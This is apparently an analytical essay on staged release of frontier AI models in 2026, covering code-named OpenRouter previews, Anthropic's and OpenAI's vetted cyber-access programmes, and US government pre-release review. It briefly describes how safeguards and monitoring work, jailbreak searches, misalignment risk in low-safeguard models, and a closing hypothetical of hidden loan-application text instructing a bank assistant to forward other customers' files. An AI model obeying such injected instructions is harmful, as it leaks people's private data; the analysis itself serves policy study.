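In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard differed from the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena promised to add the downloadable version and tighten its policies. To have a score from early access through Arena listed at launch, a developer must now confirm in writing that the model tested is identical to the one it will release.

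### Code names on OpenRouter

Arena's visitors mostly try a model for a few minutes. Developers who want to observe longer use can offer a model through a router, a service that passes requests to many companies' models through a single API. Many users of OpenRouter, a large router, are programmers who connect it to coding tools.

On April 3, 2025, OpenRouter listed a free model called Quasar Alpha, describing it only as an upcoming model from "one of the model labs". According to OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025), this was the first time it had let all its users try a model before its public release. It warned them that it would log every prompt and answer so that it and the laboratory could study how people used the model. A second code name, Optimus Alpha, followed. On April 14, OpenRouter announced in *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) that both had been tests of OpenAI's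 GPT-4.1, which was now on sale. It shut down the free versions immediately and did not redirect requests to the paid model, to avoid unexpected bills.

*We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a blog post by the coding-tool company Roo Code, explains that error messages, message identifiers and the way a model splits text into tokens can all reveal the model's developer. OpenRouter had to hide such clues to keep the developer secret during a two-week trial.

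OpenAI used the method again that November, and several Chinese developers followed in 2026. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) and *Hunter Alpha* (2026) pages now identify those models as early versions of Z.ai's GLM-5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. The table lists five cases and the conditions OpenRouter gave for users' data.

| Code name | Listed | Later identified as | Use of prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
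| Quasar Alpha | April 3, 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Logged for OpenRouter and the developer |
| Polaris Alpha | November 6, 2025 | Early snapshot of GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | Logged; may be used to improve the model |
| Pony Alpha | February 6, 2026 | Early version of GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Logged; may be used to improve the model |
| Hunter Alpha | March 11, 2026 | Early version of MiMo-V2-Pro (Xiaomi) | Logged; may be used to improve the model |
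| Ox Alpha | August 20, 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | Retained by the developer; not used for training |

Testing a model anonymously is fairer because users judge it without knowing who made it. Anonymity also lets a developer drop a disappointing model without embarrassment. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* suggests that companies may hide their names to experiment more freely, and lists ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba among those that did so in 2026.

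Keeping a model's developer secret can also attract publicity. Programmers discussed Ox Alpha on YouTube and Reddit, and the chief executive of the payments company Stripe called it "very impressive". One developer ran it on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and it scored more than 80%, against 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He warned that ten tasks were too few to rely on. On the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

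Heavy use is weak evidence of a model's quality when the model is free. MindStudio's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a post on a software vendor's blog, puts total use of Ox Alpha at 44 trillion tokens. That figure may be unreliable, because the same post describes "months" of attempts to identify a model whose anonymous preview lasted six days. Even an accurate count would not show how many of the programmers who used the model would have paid for it.

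Users who tried to work out which company was receiving their requests had mixed success. A tool that compares the technical behaviour of anonymous models matched Ox Alpha to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of nine checks, though its author cautioned that this proved only shared infrastructure. Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was its model when it released it on August 26. Some developers wrongly suspected that Hunter Alpha, a Xiaomi model, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An engineer quoted in a news story carried by LexisNexis thought the model's style of reasoning was probably the strongest clue pointing to DeepSeek.

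According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page, the anonymous provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous previews were broader and covered training. The coding tool OpenCode offered the same model with a promise of zero retention. A business could not check any of these promises against the provider's own policies without knowing who the provider was. In January 2025 the US government had also put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. A company's lawyers might have approved Ox Alpha anyway, but they could not consider the listing until they knew who had made the model.

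### When a test is a release

Bengio and colleagues' definition of release includes access through an API. By that definition, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on August 20, when anyone with an OpenRouter account could use it, and published the weights six days later. Arena counts a model as unreleased only if its weights are closed and no public API or service offers it. Its rules lead to much the same answer, since the API was public even though the model had a code name.

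Partnership on AI recommends that developers deploy frontier models in "limited, experimental environments" before considering full deployment, and adapt their plans to what they learn. It does not set a maximum number of users for these environments. The number of users would be a poor test of whether a deployment is limited, because ten thousand Deloitte consultants working under contract are easier to supervise than a hundred anonymous visitors.

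A better way to tell a test from a release is to ask whether the developer chooses who gets in and whether people use the model for their own purposes. Google's early access for consultancies would count as a test if it stays within the selected firms. Quasar Alpha and Ox Alpha were releases, because people the developer hadn't chosen could use them for real work. Bing is a closer case because it had a waiting list, but Microsoft was admitting members of the public to a search engine, so for them GPT-4 was released in February.

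Developers could reply that if every preview counts as a release, they will hold fewer previews and launch with less evidence. That worry is reasonable for paperwork, and a full public report could wait until the official launch. Tests for dangerous capabilities need to come before the preview, because a developer cannot take back answers the model has already given. This would apply to Quasar Alpha even though OpenAI could switch it off on the day it launched GPT-4.1.

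## Access for approved organisations first

A developer that finds a dangerous capability during testing can still release the model to people it trusts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both did this for cybersecurity. A model that can find a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program) can help the program's owner repair it, but can also help an attacker write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Both companies set up programmes that give vetted defenders a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that other customers cannot use.

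### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members could use the model through the Claude API, Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so three of the launch partners also hosted it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

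Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

On May 22, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

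Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic applied that last proportion to the whole set:

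6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,900

The estimate is sound only if the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. Anthropic added that most of the reports were still within the 90 days customarily allowed for a fix before the finder publishes the flaw, and that it had probably missed some unannounced patches.

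In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 confirmed patches at all levels of severity, or less than 1% of everything found by its estimate. That percentage is misleading because it compares patches in open-source projects with flaws that partners found mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many of those flaws the partners had fixed. It had good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but it could have published the number of repairs without helping attackers.

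### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

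Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. Admitting them 150 at a time would take more than a thousand rounds. A week later, on June 9, Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available and limited Mythos 5, the same model without the safety classifiers, to customers who already had Mythos Preview.

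The timing is surprising because on June 2 Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It had also explained that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, and it seems to have settled for strong ones. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as broadly available but blocked from dual-use cyber work, which includes much of what professional defenders do, so they still had a reason to apply for Mythos.

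A US government directive temporarily suspended access to both models, but Anthropic continued to release Mythos and Fable models in pairs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 from August 31 and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 from November 9, with each Mythos model limited to approved partners.

In August Anthropic also began offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Business customers on its Enterprise plan can scan their own code with Claude Security, a tool that runs Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model towards harmful work. This is persuasive for private code, but the protection is weaker for open-source code because an attacker could copy a public project, present it as their own and receive a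 list of its weaknesses.

### How an organisation qualifies

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which at first let approved security professionals use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On October 6, Anthropic added Mythos models, divided the programme into three tiers and assigned Glasswing members to the highest. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in December.

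| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

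Suppose the security team at the clerk's bank wants to confirm a suspected flaw in the bank's login page, and Claude blocks the request. An administrator applies for Defense Access through Anthropic's Verification Portal. She gives the bank's legal name, address and registration number, proves her identity and describes the team's work. She also attests that staff log in with more than a password and that the bank replaces its API keys, the codes its software uses to reach Claude, at least every seven days. An independent researcher would show a government photo ID and perhaps take a selfie.

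The bank may also have a red team that attacks the bank's own systems to test them. For Red Team Access, the administrator must name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and send evidence such as the testers' professional certificates. The bank must also attest to background checks and control the devices the team uses. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

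Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards. The biology classifiers stay on, and Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Members may still find permitted work blocked. They must normally accept data retention, for at least 30 days with Mythos and Fable models, so that automated systems can flag suspicious use for people to review.

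After approval, the bank's administrator has to switch on access for particular staff. A bank can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people. If it exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within it. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

The bank may use its access only on its own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and its own staff must operate the model and review everything the client receives. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

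### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people who could give more proof they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its capabilities and safeguards.

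Under the programme's contract, a company may give access only to its own staff, for defensive and authorised work. It must report changes to the information in its application and may not share its credentials. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. If someone misuses the customer's credentials and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, with no cap. A large bank can probably accept that clause more easily than a three-person security firm.

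On August 10 OpenAI expanded the programme with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the filters around it. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to do better at specialised security tasks and to refuse fewer of them.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol had learned in training to refuse them. OpenAI wrote the test and chose requests from the most sensitive end of security work, so the 2.0% is a poor measure of Blue's usefulness for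 everyday defence.

Vetting users does not remove every risk. OpenAI warned that a model with reduced safeguards can do harm through misalignment, pursuing aims its user did not intend, as well as through misuse. The company advised customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to limit what the model may do.

Both tiers became available on Amazon Bedrock on August 11. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) states that customers must enrol in OpenAI's programme to use them there. Customers can apply to OpenAI directly or ask their AWS account team for guidance, and AWS opens access after OpenAI approves them. At launch, AWS offered the models only in its Northern Virginia region.

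The two developers divide the work with their cloud hosts differently. The table compares Anthropic's programme on Google's Agent Platform with Daybreak on Bedrock.

| Task | Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Decides who qualifies | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Runs the model | Google | AWS |
| Opens access | The customer, in Anthropic's portal and Google's settings | AWS, after OpenAI's approval |
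| Handles flagged requests | The customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic; people can review flags | AWS keeps them for up to 30 days; only software processes them |
| Can end approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Amazon (2026) promises Daybreak customers that they do not have to share data with OpenAI and that nobody can access their prompts. It says they can also ask for zero data retention. OpenAI therefore relies on AWS's software to catch approved customers who misuse the model on Bedrock.

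Anthropic requires human review of flagged activity by default, but Bedrock does not support such review. For now, Bedrock customers can join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program only if Anthropic has already exempted them from data retention, which also excuses them from its usual monitoring. Anthropic plans to admit more Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

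On December 1, OpenAI and AWS added newer models to Bedrock, with GPT-6 Cyber in Red and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Blue. OpenAI also offered up to $25 million in credits to AWS customers in essential services. Each customer can receive $50,000 and must spend it by March 31, 2027. The full $25 million would cover 500 customers. OpenAI named JPMorgan Chase, which had also been a launch partner in Glasswing, as an example of a customer.

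### Leaks, errors and exclusions

In April, Bloomberg reported that a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), which summarised the report, one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group had used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. If the report is right, careful screening of Glasswing's members would not have prevented the access, because it came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

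OpenAI corrected what it calls a technical issue in its identity verification, removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again. It did not explain the issue, but the remedy suggests that it had approved some people without checking them properly. Legitimate researchers among them lost access because of OpenAI's mistake.

OpenAI also tightened its rules for individuals, who now need a physical security key to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave September 1 as the deadline, after which members without a key would return to ordinary access. OpenAI's help page later gave existing members until October 1.

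Other defenders cannot join at all. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region or to anyone under 18. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers a country's laws and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against diversion, but they could exclude a hospital's security team because of national laws it does not control.

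Small firms face a different obstacle. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. A new firm therefore has to find its first clients without the tools its established competitors use. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the two developers now help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

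Defenders outside the programmes must use more heavily guarded models, and many have met high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Access has widened, however. In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model, but by October an independent researcher with a paid Claude plan could apply to use one.

### What a head start is worth

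There is a reasonable case against staging access to hosted models by user group. Most new models are only slightly better than their predecessors, so they add little to what attackers can already do. If a developer also tested a model thoroughly, left an adequate margin for error, made its safeguards hard to jailbreak and monitored its use closely, it could give everyone access on the first day with very little loss of safety.

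This argument fits Mythos Preview poorly because the improvement appears to have been large. Mozilla's tenfold increase is one sign, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Neither result settles that dispute, because Mozilla compared Mythos with an older Claude model and the institute tested attacks rather than the search for flaws in code. But a model that can carry out a whole attack is a good candidate for a restricted release even if its competitors find bugs equally well.

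Anthropic acknowledged in May and June that the other safeguards were not ready either. Users who connect a model to their own software may also get it to do more than the developer did in its tests. Claude Security limits this risk by letting customers use Mythos 5 only through Anthropic's own tool. Users with API access have much more freedom, so the case for vetting them is stronger.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5. Mozilla used part of that time to fix hundreds of flaws in its browser. By late May, volunteer maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and giving more organisations the model would have added to their backlog. Anthropic's later fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security addresses that backlog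 more directly, since part of it pays for patching.

Some defenders did well without special access. In three weeks, customers using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. A company with capable engineers and a long list of known flaws may gain more from such a model than from a place in Glasswing.

Part of the head start remained after Fable 5's general release, because the model's classifiers still block much of the work an attacker would want. But these classifiers cover only Anthropic's model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those companies published its model's weights, attackers could run the model on their own machines without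 anyone's approval.

The argument against staged release still looks right for ordinary upgrades. A slightly better model gives attackers little extra help, and restricting it shuts out small firms and foreign hospitals as well as attackers. Before a developer limits a model to chosen customers, it should be able to identify a specific dangerous capability that people cannot already get elsewhere.

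## Government review before general release

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own rules for who could join their cybersecurity programmes. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in such decisions, and for about two weeks it helped decide which customers could use OpenAI's newest general-purpose models. President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary review of powerful models before release, but the White House asked OpenAI to limit its launch before agencies had worked out how the review would operate.

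### The order of June 2

The government already tested some models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, officials prepared a more formal process.

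Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours before. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American developers.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The shorter period makes the testers' workload more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. Testers would have been reviewing about six models at any time if each review had taken 90 days, compared with about two if each had taken 30.

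*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order from the Executive Office of the President, applies to what it calls a "covered frontier model", a term unrelated to Anthropic's Covered Models. It requires agencies to develop classified benchmarks for a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

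Classifying the benchmarks helps prevent developers from training their models on the test questions and foreign governments from learning which attacks worry the United States most. But a developer cannot run a classified test itself, so it has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the model's security and the developer's intellectual property. The developer and the government can also select "trusted partners" together, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Mondaq points out that the order has no criteria for choosing these partners.

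Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step could give the government access for a month and partners access for another month before selling the model to anyone else. Because 30 days is a maximum, the developer could also give the government only two days.

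The order also addresses cyber defence. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed. This could help open-source maintainers with the backlog that Project Glasswing created. The Department of Homeland Security must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

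Section 3, which contains the review, ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer does not limit the government's other legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer that felt forced to take part could not sue over a breach of the order, but it could still argue that officials had acted without authority from Congress.

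### GPT-5.6

On June 24, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had requested it, The Information reported. That day he also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, had made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

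On June 25, Altman wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped a wider release would follow a couple of weeks later.

The preview began on June 26. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that selected partners could use them through the API and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, but does not name the partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* both put the number at about 20, fewer than half the number that had access to Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing's first weeks. The Next Web also reported that Sol was available through Amazon Bedrock, which OpenAI's announcement does not mention.

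OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in public than Altman had in his memo. In the announcement, it said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it shared names, the government gave feedback, and the list would grow the following week. Feedback is legally weaker than approval, but OpenAI had already limited the whole launch at the government's request, so it would probably have dropped any customer officials objected to.

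On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI made the models generally available on July 9.

Altman had posted on June 26 that the limited preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". Counting from that date, the public waited

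(30 − 26) + 9 = 13 days.

The government's request may not explain all of that delay. OpenAI's own stated reason for a phased release was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also planned two more weeks of human red-teaming, in which experts attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Without the request, OpenAI might have done this work after an open launch, as Altman implied in his post, or it might have waited anyway.

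The wait also applied to Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Officials had some grounds for including Terra, because OpenAI reported strong cyber improvements in all three versions on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. But customers who only wanted a cheaper way to do work such as summarizing loan files also had to wait.

### After the August deadline

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

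The review framework remained secret in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to large companies. Developers who publish their weights especially need to know the rules in advance, because they cannot withdraw a model if the NSA later classifies it as covered.

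The order calls for classified benchmarks but does not require the framework itself to be classified. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish how long each stage lasts, how officials choose partners and what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision.

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, asked which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute might have to wait for an American review to finish before receiving a new model.

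By December the administration was also working with developers on a separate agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set deadlines for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Progress on this accord is not evidence that the June framework is working, because the accord relies on checks by the companies and the auditors they hire, while the June order has government agencies test the models.

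It is difficult to tell from a launch alone whether a later model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, went through the framework, because developers also limit launches for other reasons, such as scarce computing power. A statement that the government had tested the model would not be enough either, because both companies have separate agreements with CAISI. The developer or the government would have to confirm that the model had gone through review under the June order.

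### How voluntary is the review?

The administration said little publicly about why it wanted to limit GPT-5.6. According to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), a White House official told CNN that the government was working with AI companies on "shared approaches" to the technology's challenges. An unnamed source gave Axios a more specific reason: GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Gold's source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model on a par with Mythos.

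OpenAI also reported that in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some components of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in its own safety framework. The government could reasonably use a lower threshold, since an attacker with some skill might be able to turn those components into a working attack.

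OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the restrictions kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the cyber defenders who needed them. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability and promised to help the administration develop a "repeatable process" for future releases.

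OpenAI supports some government testing. On the day Trump signed the order, it had called for CAISI to conduct mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder observed that this requirement would favour large, well-funded companies. OpenAI seems willing to accept a test with known rules that its competitors must also pass, but not a permanent arrangement in which officials review its customer list.

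Several critics considered the arrangement a licensing system without a law behind it. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models, but transparently and fairly.

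A commentary in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a mandatory permit system without an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress. The courts would quickly stop any attempt without that authority. Officials may therefore prefer an informal request, which leaves no formal decision for a judge to review. A company that hopes for approval within two weeks also has little reason to sue.

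Frazier and Rozenshtein criticized government by phone call a month before the GPT-5.6 preview, and the call in their title was the one that stopped Trump from signing the draft order. They supported the order as a modest measure, though they acknowledged that officials could use the selection of partners to favor some companies over others. Without the order, they expected the government to get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Much the same thing happened with GPT-5.6. Trump had signed the order by then, but the agencies had not yet finished the framework.

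The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models were an implicit threat to other developers. OpenAI gave up its planned open launch two weeks after the controls took effect, which supports this view. But Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it is unlikely that OpenAI cooperated only out of fear. Still, letting officials help choose a model's customers is a much larger concession than showing them the model, and Anthropic's experience probably made OpenAI more willing to make it.

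According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use its choice of partners against companies it was in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the decision. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving one political party's national committee a new model before an election while denying it to the other. Both warnings are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect favouritism if both the criteria and the list of partners were secret.

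Some commentary supports government involvement. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticises an earlier White House intervention over Mythos for lacking specific legal authority and a clear threshold, but argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy such capabilities. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as a sound foundation for a mandatory system, despite the order's disclaimer.

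The benchmark is the easier part of the arrangement to defend because it could identify a dangerous capability before anyone restricts a model. That is better than relying on officials' general impression that a model resembles Mythos. Approving individual customers requires further rules. Anthropic publishes the conditions for each tier of its Cyber Verification Program, so a rejected bank can see what it must change before it reapplies, but a bank that the government kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no comparable list.

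### What reviewers can test

The order's benchmarks measure what a model can do. Officials reportedly also wanted to know whether GPT-5.6's safeguards were adequate, which has to be tested on a different version of the model.

To measure what a model can do, reviewers need a version that will attempt the tasks they give it. In OpenAI's Daybreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused most advanced security requests even without its filters, so an agency that tested only this version could easily mistake its refusals for inability.

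To measure the safeguards, reviewers need to attack the version that customers will use. GPT-5.6 has several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers check its output as it writes. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, then withhold the answer if it breaks the rules. OpenAI can also review a user's account for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Reviewers can attack the first layers within a few weeks, but account reviews are harder to assess because they depend on how real users behave over time.

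Thorough attacks also take a great deal of computing. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts. An agency that wanted to match this within 30 days would need

700,000 / (30 × 24) ≈ 970

such processors running continuously. It might do better to check OpenAI's results and spend its own time on methods of attack that only intelligence agencies know.

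Safeguards can also change after the review. OpenAI used the preview partly to find where its safeguards blocked legitimate work, and it planned to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. The safeguards customers had in July may therefore have differed somewhat from those officials saw in June. Reviewers could address this by repeating their most important attacks on the final version, which should take much less time than a full review.

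Government testers cannot check products that do not exist yet. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack or real workflow. Suppose the company behind the bank clerk's assistant switches to GPT-5.6 and, some months later, lets the assistant send emails. A fraudster submits a loan application with hidden text telling the assistant to forward other customers' files. Government testers might have found that the model usually ignores such instructions, but they could not have checked whether this assistant can open those files or whether staff must approve each email before it goes out.

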